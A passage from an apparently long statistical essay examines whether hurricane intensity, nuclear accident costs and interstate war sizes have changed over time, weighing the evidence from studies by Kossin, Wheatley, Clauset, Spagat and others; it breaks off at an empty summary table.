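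The extra fixes are in the upper middle of the distribution, which fits neither a uniform percentage rise in wind speeds nor a heavier tail in the sense used above. A uniform rise would produce the largest proportional gains in the highest category, because strong winds become rare so quickly as speed increases, and a heavier tail would also show most clearly there. By rough interpolation from the shares in Welch's data, a uniform rise of 3 percent would increase the category 5 share by a quarter or more and the major share by only a few percent. Instead, the major share rose by 11 percent and the category 5 share fell from 3.7 to 3.2 percent.

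The uniform record is weakest for the most intense storms, which do the most damage, and its images may hide a rise in their share. These storms tend to have small eyes, and images with a resolution of 8 kilometres blur any eye less than about 20 kilometres across, so the program may underestimate the storms' intensity. The small number of these storms is another possible explanation for the fall in the original data, and Welch (2022), in *Disaggregating the Increase in Tropical Cyclone Intensity in Kossin et al*, considered it plausible. Category 5 fixes are only about 3 percent of the total, so chance could easily produce a fall from 3.7 to 3.2 percent.

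### The prediction from theory

Meteorologists expected storms to become more intense before the uniform record existed. A tropical cyclone works as a heat engine, taking in heat from evaporation at the warm sea surface and releasing it in the cold air at the top of the storm. Friction with the sea removes energy faster as the wind strengthens, and the wind speed at which friction balances the heat supply is the storm's potential intensity, V. In the standard theory:

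V² = (C_k/C_D) × (T_s − T_o)/T_o × Δk

T_s is the temperature of the sea surface and T_o that of the outflowing air aloft, both in kelvin. Δk is the difference in heat content, including the heat stored in water vapour, between air saturated at the sea's temperature and the air just above the sea. C_k and C_D measure how readily the surface exchanges heat and momentum with the air. A warmer sea usually increases Δk, but because V depends on the square root of Δk, a 10 percent rise in Δk raises V by about 5 percent. The air aloft also warms, which further limits the gain, so theory predicts a small increase in V.

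Kossin and two colleagues had already built a uniform record of storm intensity for 1982 to 2009, in which most quantiles rose but none significantly. They then simulated the trend in intensity that the observed rise in potential intensity should cause. The simulated trend was about as steep as the real one but had only a 50 to 60 percent chance of reaching significance in 28 years, so the lack of significance was weak evidence against the prediction.

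The ratio of a steady trend to its standard error grows as the length of the record to the power 1.5. If the noise is similar, the chance of a significant result should rise to between 90 and 95 percent after 39 years. The 39-year record did show a significant trend (p = 0.02). A rise that strong is about eight times as likely if the predicted trend is real as it is by chance. Someone who had given the prediction even odds would now give it a probability of nearly 90 percent. Without a prediction, the same p-value would be weaker evidence, because a researcher could have reported a rise or a fall in any of several measures.

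This calculation compares the prediction only with random noise, although slow natural cycles can also produce a rise lasting decades. It also considers only the direction of change. The theory led Kossin and colleagues to expect the largest proportional increases among the strongest storms, and the uniform record doesn't show that.

Welch also found little support in year-to-year changes. From 1990 to 2024, in the North Atlantic and the three Pacific storm basins, the major share never rose significantly when potential intensity did. In the North Atlantic, a rise in potential intensity went with more fixes at both hurricane and major strength, which needn't change the major share. In the Pacific, the link was weak or inconsistent. But storms cool the sea beneath them, so an active season lowers the measured potential intensity and partly hides any positive link.

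### Differences between basins

The table gives the major share of hurricane-strength fixes in each basin, first from the *Correction* and then from Welch's extension to 2023.

| Basin | 1979–1997 | 1998–2017 | 1979–2000 | 2001–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Atlantic | 23.1% | 39.7% | 34.7% | 47.4% |
| Eastern North Pacific | 31.5% | 33.1% | 38.1% | 40.4% |
| Western North Pacific | 43.4% | 41.3% | 50.8% | 51.5% |
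| North Indian | 18.4% | 19.1% | 29.2% | 41.2% |
| South Indian | 27.5% | 35.4% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| South Pacific | 30.7% | 35.8% | 40.5% | 46.7% |
| World | 34.0% | 37.3% | 42.7% | 47.3% |

The North Atlantic contributes most of the increase. When Jewson and Lewis excluded it, the worldwide rise up to 2017 remained but was no longer significant (p = 0.09). The western North Pacific, which has the most fixes of any basin, shows almost no change.

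As with terrorists' weapons, a change in the mix, here of ocean basins, can alter the worldwide share of fixes at major-hurricane strength. The North Atlantic's portion of all hurricane-strength fixes rose from 8 to 18 percent. Because it had a low major share in the early years, that shift alone would have lowered the worldwide figure from 34.0 to 33.0 percent. The worldwide rise therefore came from changes within basins, which added 4.2 points, about 70 percent of them from the North Atlantic.

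Kossin and colleagues note that single basins have fewer storms and are more exposed to regional climate cycles, so results would probably differ between basins even if the global change is real. They also suggest that the trend in the western North Pacific is flat because storm tracks there have moved towards the pole, into areas with lower potential intensity. This shift could cancel the effect of warmer water, but it also means that warmer water doesn't always bring stronger storms.

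### Record length and natural variability

The evidence that the share of intense storms is rising depends partly on data from the 1980s. Welch found a rise of 1.5 points per decade for 1990–2024 across the four basins he studied, but it was not significant. A shorter record makes a trend less likely to be significant. A trend that gives p = 0.010 over the 45 years to 2023 would give only about p = 0.08 over 35 years if it continued at the same pace, so Welch's result is compatible with the earlier finding.

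The trend in the North Atlantic is especially sensitive to the starting date because the ocean's surface temperature rises and falls over several decades. With help from aircraft measurements, Welch traced the major share there back to 1945. It fell until 1973, stayed flat until 1989 and has risen since 1990, so the satellite record starts near a low point. Welch could not separate the effect of potential intensity from that of this cycle. Kossin and colleagues accept that the cycle appears as a trend in their data and complicates the interpretation. They consider some human influence on the global increase likely, but do not claim to have formally detected it or estimated its size.

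Landfalls provide a longer record. Pielke finds no trend in major or minor hurricane landfalls in the western North Pacific and North Atlantic from 1950 to 2024, and notes that the 1970s were unusually quiet. In *Global Tropical Cyclone Landfalls*, however, Pielke finds that major landfalls worldwide increased from 1970 to 2025 while minor ones did not. Whether there is a trend again depends on the starting year. But landfalls are a small sample, with 19 worldwide in 2025, seven of them major. At that rate, 50 years would yield fewer than 1,000 storms, less than a third of the number needed in each period to detect a shift from 34 to 37 percent.

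## Nuclear accidents: fewer events and a heavier tail

Costly nuclear accidents are several times rarer per reactor than they were in the 1970s, yet two of them, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, caused most of the damage on record. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, concluded that the event rate had fallen while the tail of the severity distribution had become much heavier. The evidence for the falling rate is strong, but the evidence for the heavier tail depends on a handful of accidents, and researchers' cost estimates for some of them have changed several-fold.

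### The record

The 2015 paper, a preprint released before the journal version, lists 174 accidents at nuclear energy facilities between 1946 and 2014 whose cost could be estimated. The facilities include mines and fuel plants as well as reactors, and the accidents come from academic papers, company filings, press releases and newspapers. The cost includes damaged property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, all in 2013 dollars, plus $6 million for each death. Because small accidents often go unreported, the analysis covers only those that cost at least $20 million.

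The measure of exposure is the number of reactors in operation, which grew steeply until about 1990 and then levelled off. The finding that accidents became less frequent depends on this choice. The record has 44 accidents above the threshold in the 34 years to 1979 and 59 in the 35 years after that, so the number per calendar year rose from 1.3 to 1.7 while the rate per reactor fell.

### The fall in the rate

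Wheatley and colleagues assumed that the number of accidents in year t follows a Poisson distribution with mean v × λ, where v is the number of reactors and λ the rate per reactor. They let λ change by a constant percentage each year:

log λ = β₀ + β₁ × (t − 1970)

The estimates were −4.16 for β₀ and −0.049 for the slope β₁ (standard error 0.010). These estimates imply 0.016 accidents per reactor in 1970, falling by about 5 percent a year to 0.002 in 2014.

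A sudden drop fits the data better than a steady decline. The researchers fitted separate regressions before and after Chernobyl and compared them with a single regression for the whole period, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The AIC was 159 with the break and 165 without it. Neither period has a significant trend (p = 0.46 and 0.45), but the fitted rate drops from about 0.010 just before the accident to 0.004 just after it. The researchers had already seen signs of a change around 1986 when they chose the date, and counting the date as a fitted parameter would reduce the gap in AIC from 6 to 4. Still, Chernobyl was a natural date to test because the accident changed the industry.

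Since 1990 the rate has averaged 0.0034 accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), with a standard error of 0.0006. For 2015 the preprint recommends a rate of 0.002 to 0.003, or about one accident a year from the 388 reactors then operating.

The accident rate itself is less certain than its decline. From 1980 to 2014, North America had 7.4 recorded accidents per 1,000 reactor-years and Western Europe had 2.5. North American reactors may have had accidents more often, but the search relied on English-language newspapers and documents such as utility filings, so it probably missed more accidents elsewhere.

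### The change in severity

The median cost was $283 million for the 44 accidents before 1980 and $77 million for the 59 after. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected the hypothesis that costs in the two groups came from the same distribution (p = 0.015). For the later group, the estimated tail exponent α was about 0.55 and stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 for any threshold from $20 million to $1 billion.

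The fitted curve gives roughly the right median. A Pareto distribution has half its events above u × 2^(1/α), which is $71 million when u is $20 million and α is 0.55, close to the actual median of $77 million. The early accidents don't follow a Pareto distribution from the same threshold. Their median of $283 million would require an α of 0.26, and about four of the 44 should then have cost more than Fukushima. But the costliest, at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado in 1957, cost $8.2 billion. The shape therefore changed from a curve that bends downward to a nearly straight power law, and comparing two values of α can't describe that change.

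The p-value of 0.015 is little evidence of a change in the worst accidents, because the test rejects on a wide gap in the middle of the distribution. By the fitted curve, about 77 percent of the later accidents cost less than $283 million, compared with half of the early ones. For any threshold above $3.5 billion, the shares of early and late accidents that exceed it differ by at most about 5 percentage points. The p-value is also somewhat too small, because Wheatley and colleagues noticed the change around 1980 in a plot before they tested it. If they would have accepted any of four dates, the corrected value could be as high as 0.06. A single lognormal curve also fits the accidents from all years together (p = 0.73), so the pooled record alone shows no sign of a change.

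The researchers then compared 1980–1989 with 1990–2014 and found no further change (p = 0.98). The samples are too small to support their description of the distribution as very stable since 1980. With roughly 26 and 33 accidents, even the more powerful F test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if α had doubled or halved.

### Where the curves cross

The next table combines the rate and the severities. Each early rate is the share of early accidents above a given size, multiplied by 12 per 1,000 reactor-years, the regression's estimate for 1975. Each later rate is the number of accidents above that size from 1980 to 2014, divided by the 13,900 reactor-years in that period. The later figures for $283 million come from the fitted Pareto curve, and the other later figures come from the preprint's list of the 15 costliest accidents.

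| Cost at least | Share of accidents before 1980 | Share from 1980 | Per 1,000 reactor-years before 1980 | Per 1,000 reactor-years from 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | 100% | 100% | 12 | 4.2 |
| $283 million | 50% | 23% | 6 | 1.0 |
| $1.33 billion | 25% | 7% | 3 | 0.3 |
| $3 billion | 7% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $8 billion | 2% | 5% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $10 billion | 0 | 5% | 0 | 0.2 |
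| $30 billion | 0 | 3% | 0 | 0.1 |

The severity curves cross at about $3.5 billion. Below that point, a larger share of the early accidents than of the later ones exceeded any given cost, and above it the reverse is true. The exceedance rates cross at a higher cost, about $8 billion, because the later period had fewer accidents per reactor-year. Below that, the rate per reactor-year of accidents exceeding a given cost fell, with the largest drop, a factor of about ten, near $1 billion.

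The risk of accidents costing more than $8 billion may have risen, but the record before 1980 is too short to tell. The 44 accidents in that period occurred at a rate of at least 12 per 1,000 reactor-years, which implies at most about 3,700 reactor-years. If accidents costing over $10 billion had been as common then as they were later (three in 13,900 reactor-years), the chance of seeing none would have been at least 45 percent. Accidents this large make up a greater share of the later record mainly because smaller ones became rarer.

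The early column also mixes accidents from different periods and kinds of site. Seven of the eleven costliest early accidents happened before 1970, when the rate was higher than in 1975, and some were at sites that made material for nuclear weapons, such as Rocky Flats.

### Safer plants or fuller reporting

Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the industry's response to Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown in Pennsylvania in March 1979, reduced moderate accidents but not extreme ones. Operators installed full-scale control-room simulators, built risk models of individual plants and rewrote their emergency instructions. The table supports the claim about moderate accidents. The rate of accidents that cost between $283 million and $3 billion fell to about a seventh of its earlier level, while the rate of those that cost between $20 million and $283 million fell only by about half.

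Fuller reporting would make small accidents seem to have declined less than they did. It can't explain the whole pattern, because better reporting of small accidents wouldn't change the rate of accidents costing more than $283 million, which fell to a sixth of its earlier level. In the companion article *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) consider it most plausible that both things happened after Three Mile Island.

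Comparing only accidents above a higher cost threshold reduces the effect of reporting. Above $283 million there were 22 early accidents and about 14 later ones. Of these, 11 early accidents and 4 later ones cost at least $1.33 billion, and chance would produce a difference in proportions that large about three times in ten. So there is good evidence that accidents above $283 million became rarer, but little evidence that their sizes changed. A change in the distribution of sizes could still exist but would be hard to detect with about 36 accidents.

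The companion article also says that accidents are "decreasing in frequency, but increasing in severity". The typical accident became cheaper, so the increase in severity can only refer to the few worst accidents.

### How much the cost estimates have moved

Published lists of the costliest accidents differ on the accidents that matter most. *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016), a University of Sussex news release, lists the 15 costliest accidents in the revised data. In 2018, Wheatley and Sornette, with new co-authors, published another database, with about 900 events, which they called "of much higher quality" than the earlier one focused on cost. An expert in nuclear technology reviewed the new database, and more than 90 percent of its events have official sources (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Open Comprehensive Nuclear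 Events Database*).

| Accident | 2015 preprint ($ billion) | 2016 list ($ billion) | 2018 database ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | not in the top 15 | not in the top 15 | 32–54 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2.8 | 11 | 110–225 |
| Chernobyl, unit 1, 1982 | not in the top 15 | 1.1 | 0.01–0.1 |
| Chernobyl, unit 4, 1986 | 32 | 259 | 213–356 |
| Tsuruga, 1995 | 15.5 | 15.5 | at most 8, if included |
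| Kashiwazaki, 2007 | not in the top 15 | not in the top 15 | 13–16 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 166 | 166 | 244–415 |

The estimated cost of Chernobyl rose eightfold within about a year. As late as March 2016, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, a newsletter article by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, still put it at about $32 billion.

Much of the disagreement is about which costs to include. The 2018 figures count money that other plants spent on new safety equipment because of an accident. These retrofits make up $100–200 billion of the total for Three Mile Island and $30–50 billion for Browns Ferry, where a fire disabled safety systems but did not melt the core. Wheatley and colleagues note that one could leave out the Three Mile Island retrofits because they were beneficial.

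Whether the tail became heavier depends on how accident costs are counted. With retrofits included, two accidents before 1980 cost more than $30 billion, Three Mile Island and Browns Ferry. The later period also has two, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but over at least four times as many reactor-years, so the rate of accidents above $30 billion would have fallen. Without retrofits, Three Mile Island cost $10–25 billion, so the early period has one accident above $10 billion, about the same rate per reactor-year as the later period. In the preprint, Three Mile Island cost $2.8 billion, so the early period has no accidents above $10 billion.

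An event's cost also doesn't always reflect its danger. An earthquake in 2007 shut down the Kashiwazaki plant in Japan for years at a cost of $13–16 billion, although the event scored 0 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. The 1999 accident at Tokaimura killed two workers and scored 4, but cost $200–300 million. According to Wheatley and colleagues, several events cost around $1 billion because of poor management and growing regulatory pressure. If regulators now keep plants closed for longer, costs can rise without any change in the accidents.

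### What depends on Chernobyl and Fukushima

The journal version, under the same title (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), keeps the main results. The rate is about 0.003 per reactor-year, the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island, and α is between 0.5 and 0.6. The dataset grew to 216 events, 104 of them above $20 million. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 percent of the total cost, and the ten costliest events for about 94 percent.

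α depends much less on these two accidents than the total does, because it is estimated from the logarithms of costs. Removing both from the preprint's data would raise α from 0.55 to about 0.63, an increase of roughly one standard error. Raising Chernobyl's cost from $32 billion to $259 billion would lower α by about 0.01. The estimate mostly reflects the other 57 accidents, but it is extrapolated to costs that few of them approached.

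Small changes in α have large effects at those sizes. With 388 reactors and 0.003 accidents per reactor-year, there is an even chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 85 years if α = 0.55, and within about 170 years if α = 0.63. Wheatley and colleagues estimated 50 years in their preprint, after adding a heavier tail for the largest accidents, which they consider outliers beyond the fitted power law, and 60 to 150 years in the journal version. The average cost is even less stable, because with α below 1 it is infinite unless something limits the largest loss. They get an expected cost of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if the limit is ten times higher.

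The claim that the tail became heavier is much more fragile. In the preprint's data, only three accidents after 1980 cost more than every accident before it. The third, at Tsuruga in Japan, has at most half that cost in the 2018 database, if it appears there at all. Without these three, the costliest accident after 1980 would have cost $2.1 billion, less than seven of the earlier ones, and severity would have fallen across the whole distribution.

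### Evidence from near misses

Near misses provide far more data on severe accidents than the accidents themselves. These near misses, called precursors, are events that would have damaged a reactor core if something else had also gone wrong. Analysts estimate the probability that each precursor would have led to core damage, add up these probabilities, and divide by reactor-years to get the expected frequency of core damage. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* and found that the frequency in the United States fell by about two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island. Their average for 1980 onwards is 0.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, compared with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of 23 for 1969–1979.

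This suggests that American plants reduced the risk of the worst accidents as well as of moderate ones. But the method relies on models of how plants fail, and between 2000 and 2010 the commission's models missed 30 percent of the significant precursors. The models may also understate rare external shocks, such as the tsunami that struck Fukushima.

In Japan, South Korea and India, the Fukushima disaster and the near misses at a neighbouring plant contribute 12.1 of the estimated 13.5 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. One tsunami caused all these events, so they are weak evidence about how often separate accidents happen. Chernobyl contributes about half of the estimate for Eastern Europe. Outside the United States, the probabilities are very imprecise because the researchers derived them from scores on the international scale.

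The worldwide record is compatible with about 1 core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Two accidents occurred in the 13,900 reactor-years after 1980, if Fukushima counts once. The chance of at least two in that many reactor-years would be 40 percent at a rate of 1 per 10,000, but about 1 percent at 1 per 100,000, a rate some safety studies report.

Researchers at ETH Zurich have since built *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*, with 1,250 events chosen for their value as precursors. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, report that precursor severities follow a Pareto distribution and that external factors account for 95 percent of the risk. They calculate that new designs focused on those factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one in 300 years for the world's reactors. Such an improvement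 would take a long time to confirm from the accident record, because a century without an accident that large has a 72 percent chance at the lower rate and a 44 percent chance at the rate implied by α = 0.55.

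## Interstate wars since 1823

No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many soldiers as either World War. Researchers disagree about whether that reflects a real change or good luck, even when they study the same list of wars. The Correlates of War list includes 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Some researchers find no change in these wars, and others find that wars became smaller around 1950. A study of a longer list finds that wars became rarer. The answers differ mainly because some researchers tested how often wars start, others how large they grow, and others how often they pass a given size relative to the world's population.

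### Three periods on one list

The historian John Gaddis called the decades after the Second World War the "long peace". The table divides the list into the period before the First World War, the period in which both World Wars began, and the years since. A large war is one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, a threshold that a quarter of the wars reached.

| Year the war began | Wars | Wars per year | Large wars | Share that were large | Years per large war |
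| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1823–1913 | 38 | 0.42 | 9 | 24% | 10 |
| 1914–1939 | 18 | 0.69 | 10 | 56% | 3 |
| 1940–2003 | 39 | 0.61 | 5 | 13% | 13 |

The counts of large wars come from Clauset. The totals follow from counts of the same list of wars in Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel's *After the Hemoclysm* and in Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*.

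Wars on this list did not become rarer after 1939. There were 56 in the 117 years to 1939 and 39 in the next 64 years, a slightly higher rate. If the true rate were constant, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

The share of wars that were large fell after 1939, but the strength of the evidence depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. Up to 1939, 19 of the 56 wars were large, or 34 percent, compared with 13 percent afterwards. If size were unrelated to date, chance would produce a gap that wide about 3 percent of the time. But more than half of the early large wars began between 1914 and 1939. If the earlier period covers only 1823–1913, the share falls from 24 to 13 percent, and chance would produce a gap that wide about a quarter of the time. Detecting a halving of the share from 24 percent, with 80 percent power, would require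 about 160 wars in each period, or about three centuries of data per period at the average pace of one war every 1.91 years.

The ten large wars of 1914–1939 are also not independent events. The list counts Japan's wars with China that began in 1931 and 1937 separately from the Second World War, but one could reasonably merge them. That would leave fewer large wars in those years and make the largest one larger.

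### Clauset's constant model

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tests whether one unchanging process could have produced the whole list of wars. It uses Richardson's model, in which new wars start at a constant rate and their sizes follow a power law. The power law (α = 0.53) fits the 51 wars above its threshold of 7,061 battle deaths well (p = 0.78), and the waiting times between wars are compatible with a constant rate (p = 0.13). Clauset's later chapter on Richardson's work extends the discussion.

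To judge whether the long peace is unusual, Clauset simulated many alternative histories. In his main simulation, every war keeps its real starting year, and its size is drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. This tests the severity of wars given their timing. If wars had become half as frequent after 1945, the simulated histories would contain the same drop, so it would not appear unusual in the test. He reached the same conclusion with two other versions that produced more varied histories.

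About 62 percent of the simulated histories contain a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars, so a quiet spell like the long peace is normal even if nothing changed. About 11 percent contain the opposite pattern, ten or more large wars within 27 years.

The 62 percent figure includes histories with a quiet spell anywhere in the two centuries. The probability is much lower for the specific period after the outbreak of the Second World War. Under the model, each of the 39 wars that began from 1940 to 2003 had about a one in four chance of being large, and five or fewer would be large in only about 5 percent of histories. The 5 percent figure overstates the evidence for a change because researchers chose the period after seeing how it turned out, but the 62 percent figure understates it because they also had independent reasons to expect a change, such as nuclear weapons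 and the founding of the United Nations.

Clauset acknowledges that his model can rule out only a dramatic change. Even a fairly dramatic change in the tail exponent, α, could go unnoticed. About 17 of the 51 wars above his threshold began after 1945. With that split, the F test would have 80 percent power only if α had risen from 0.53 to about 1.2. If α had risen to 0.8, wars with over 10 million deaths would be seven times rarer among wars above the threshold, but the test would detect the change only about three times in ten.

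The evidence for a constant rate is weak too. In Touati and colleagues' earthquake simulations, a similar test on waiting times failed to detect a doubling of the rate in most records, even with 1,000 events. Comparing the counts before and after 1940 is a better test, but it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop only if the number of wars per year had fallen by nearly 60 percent.

The constant model gives a 43 percent chance per century of at least one war as large as the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million people in battle according to the list. Clauset estimates that the long peace would have to last about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from luck.

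### A change in sizes around 1950

Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same 95 wars and reached a different conclusion. They searched for the date that best divides the war sizes into two groups, rather than fixing one in advance, and modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths, not only the tail. The most likely change point was 1950, after which they think wars may have become less deadly.

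The date of the change is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort found the clearest change in 1965, according to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War is the best guess but that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. He added that the earlier and later wars clearly differ whichever date is right.

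Modelling the whole distribution matters because 44 of the 95 wars are below Clauset's threshold and contribute nothing to his estimate of α. A model of all sizes could detect a change that a comparison of tail exponents would miss, such as medium-sized wars becoming smaller while the slope of the far tail stayed the same. The estimates are consistent with such a change. *On the decline of war* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) fitted power laws to interstate wars before and after 1945 and got nearly identical tail exponents of 0.54 and 0.55. Only five wars after 1939 were large, but three of them, in Korea, in Vietnam and between Iran and Iraq, killed roughly a million people each according to the list, which keeps the later estimate of α low.

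A model with only one change point also has to group the nineteenth century with the World Wars. The table above suggests that this matters, because the middle period differs from the other two far more than they differ from each other. In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) allowed any number of changes. They ordered wars by start date and looked for the best way to cut the list into segments, each with its own distribution of sizes. Their method scores every possible set of cuts by how well the segments fit the data, with a penalty for each extra cut. It assumes no particular shape for the distributions and gives extra weight to the largest wars.

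The researchers tested the candidate methods on simulated data before choosing one. In one test, each record had 600 events, and α changed halfway through from 1.05 to 1.55. That change is large, nearly five standard errors by the two-period calculation above, but most of the standard methods failed to identify that there was exactly one change. Many of those methods compare means or variances, which are unstable in heavy-tailed data.

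The study's preprint, *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), dates changes to around 1910 and 1950, and others to the 1830s and 1994. These changes appear whether the researchers use total deaths or deaths relative to world population. The dates around the World Wars fit the table, in which the years from 1914 to 1939 are exceptional. On this reading, 1950 marks the end of an unusually deadly forty years. This is a weaker claim than saying there was a lasting decline from the previous century's level.

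Fagan and colleagues used only the order of the wars, so their method can detect a change in sizes but not in how often wars start. They also combined interstate wars with civil, colonial and other wars. Spagat and his co-authors point out that the list's death counts for civil and colonial wars often include people who did not die in battle, while its counts for interstate wars do not. A change in the mix of wars, such as the end of colonial wars, could therefore shift the distribution of war sizes, as a change in terrorists' weapons could shift the distribution for attacks.

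### Dividing by world population

Spagat and van Weezel analysed a larger list, compiled by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, of 574 wars from 1816 to 2007, 136 of them between states. They measured the size of each war as its deaths divided by the world's population when it began. For every possible size, they calculated the share of wars up to 1945 that had reached it, and then how likely it was that so few later wars would reach it if the share had stayed the same.

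The three deadliest wars by this measure all began before 1945: the Second World War (781 deaths per 100,000 people in the world), the First World War (499) and the American Civil War (52). Three of the 362 earlier wars therefore reached 52 per 100,000. If each of the 212 later wars had the same 3 in 362 chance of doing so, the probability that none would is 17 percent. Lowering the threshold to 51 per 100,000 adds the Chinese Civil War, whose second phase began after 1945, and the probability of at most one later war that large is 47 percent. The corresponding probability was at least 5 percent at every threshold considered relevant.

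When Spagat and van Weezel moved the break from 1945 to 1950, the eight deadliest wars all fell in the earlier period. For a wide range of sizes, the test then rejected the hypothesis that the share of wars above that size was unchanged, at the 5 percent level and sometimes at the 1 percent level. The Chinese Civil War and the Korean War account for the difference in results between the two break dates. The p-values are a little too small, because the test treats the earlier share as exactly known, although it is estimated from a handful of wars. If date had no effect on size, the eight largest wars would all fall before 1950 about 4 percent of the time, and this doesn't account for the choice between two break dates.

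The result also depends on the adjustment for population. Spagat and van Weezel call the adjustment essential and don't show results without it. To reach 40 battle deaths per 100,000 people, a war had to kill about 500,000 people in battle in 1850, when the world had about 1.2 billion people, and about 2.7 million in 2007. If the distribution of deaths had stayed the same, with α = 0.54, a war would be about 40 percent as likely to pass the 2007 threshold as the 1850 one. The adjusted test can therefore reject the hypothesis that the share of wars passing the threshold is unchanged, even if the distribution of deaths hasn't changed.

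The adjusted figures still correctly measure the risk that a randomly chosen person will die in battle, which falls if the population grows and wars don't. Spagat and van Weezel make the same distinction, saying that wars could have changed in size relative to population while their absolute sizes stayed the same. But absolute sizes matter for predicting how many people the next big war will kill.

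Spagat and van Weezel found weaker evidence of a change when they used only interstate wars, which they attribute to the smaller number of wars. Clauset says he leaves out civil wars because they have different causes and include fewer very large wars.

### How wars start and how they grow

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested the frequency and severity of war separately in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). For frequency, he measured how often states use force against each other relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight. He found no lasting fall after 1945 but a marked one after the Cold War. For severity, he used battle deaths, both in total and divided by the population of the countries fighting. He fitted power laws to the wars up to the Second World War and to those after it, and couldn't reject the hypothesis that the slope had stayed the same. Like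 Clauset, he concluded that there was no evidence that the way wars escalate had changed. His comparison also has low statistical power.

It makes sense to study how often wars start separately from how severe they become, because different mechanisms may control each. Alliances or trade could make states less likely to start a war but have little effect on how far the fighting spreads. Clauset and colleagues studied escalation directly in an August 2026 paper in *Science Advances*. Using yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008, they calculated an escalation factor for each year of each war by dividing the following year's deaths by that year's deaths. A factor of 10 means that deaths rose tenfold from one year to the next.

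Escalation and de-escalation were about equally likely. Each additional year of fighting carries a 10 percent risk that annual deaths will at least roughly double and a 1 percent risk that they will rise about tenfold or more. In 44 percent of cases annual deaths didn't change, partly because the compilers often spread a war's total evenly over its years. Civil wars that kill more than about 500 people a year tend to de-escalate. The researchers found no such tendency in large interstate wars, although they had only 97 escalation factors from 18 of them.

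They then simulated wars by randomly drawing a duration, a number of deaths in the first year and a series of escalation factors from the data. The simulated sizes of civil wars closely matched the real ones, but without escalation the simulation produced too few wars of intermediate size. There was too little yearly data on interstate wars to do the same, so they adapted the civil war model by multiplying the starting sizes by 20 and drawing two escalation factors for each year instead of one. The results matched the sizes of the 95 interstate wars since 1823 well, but without escalation the model did not produce large wars.

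The simulations provide a plausible explanation of the heavy tail, in which a war becomes huge through a few large jumps that nobody could predict at the start. They provide little evidence about whether the tail changed after 1945, because the yearly data begin in 1946 and there is no earlier escalation to compare. The researchers searched for settings that would reproduce the sizes of interstate wars, so a good match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Other variations of the model also worked.

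A constant total can also hide opposite changes in different regions. Clauset suggests that wars became rarer among European powers but more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and that the two trends may have cancelled out. He thinks the trends could be causally linked, but he cannot explain why the worldwide numbers stayed so stable.

### Which wars belong on the list

Before 1920, the Correlates of War in practice counted a war as interstate only if Britain and France had diplomatic relations with the states involved. As a result, it has no interstate wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it shows China at peace until 1884, leaving out the Opium Wars. These omissions make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. The rise in the table from 0.42 wars a year before 1914 to 0.61 after 1939 may therefore reflect better coverage,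 as with the early reports of small accidents and earthquakes.

Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. It includes any war in which organised armies fought direct battles and at least 500 people died in battle, whether or not other states recognised the two sides. Most of the extra wars are from the nineteenth century. In this dataset, new wars became much less frequent after 1950. The evidence for a decline remains strong for wars above the median size, and even stronger when Spagat and colleagues divide deaths by world population.

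This is the best evidence of a rate change, but it applies only to conventional war. If fighters who would once have formed regular armies now fight as guerrillas, some conflicts will drop off the list without war becoming rarer. Spagat and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that they know of no purely unconventional war with enough battle deaths to rank among the ten largest wars of all kinds. Many of the added nineteenth-century wars were probably colonial conquests, so part of the decline may reflect the end of such conquests.

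Medicine also changes the counts. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that better care has turned many battle deaths into injuries, so some recent wars stay below the 1,000-death threshold they would have passed in an earlier century. This is a scale change that looks like a rate change. If doctors saved half of the soldiers who would otherwise have died in every war, the number of wars above any given size in the power-law range would fall by about 30 percent, even if states fought just as often and as hard. Spagat and colleagues accept that this happens, but they see the lives saved as part of the decline of war, not as evidence against it.

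### Evidence for a change in rate and in shape

The table sets out what each study tested.

| Study | Wars | What the test compares | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
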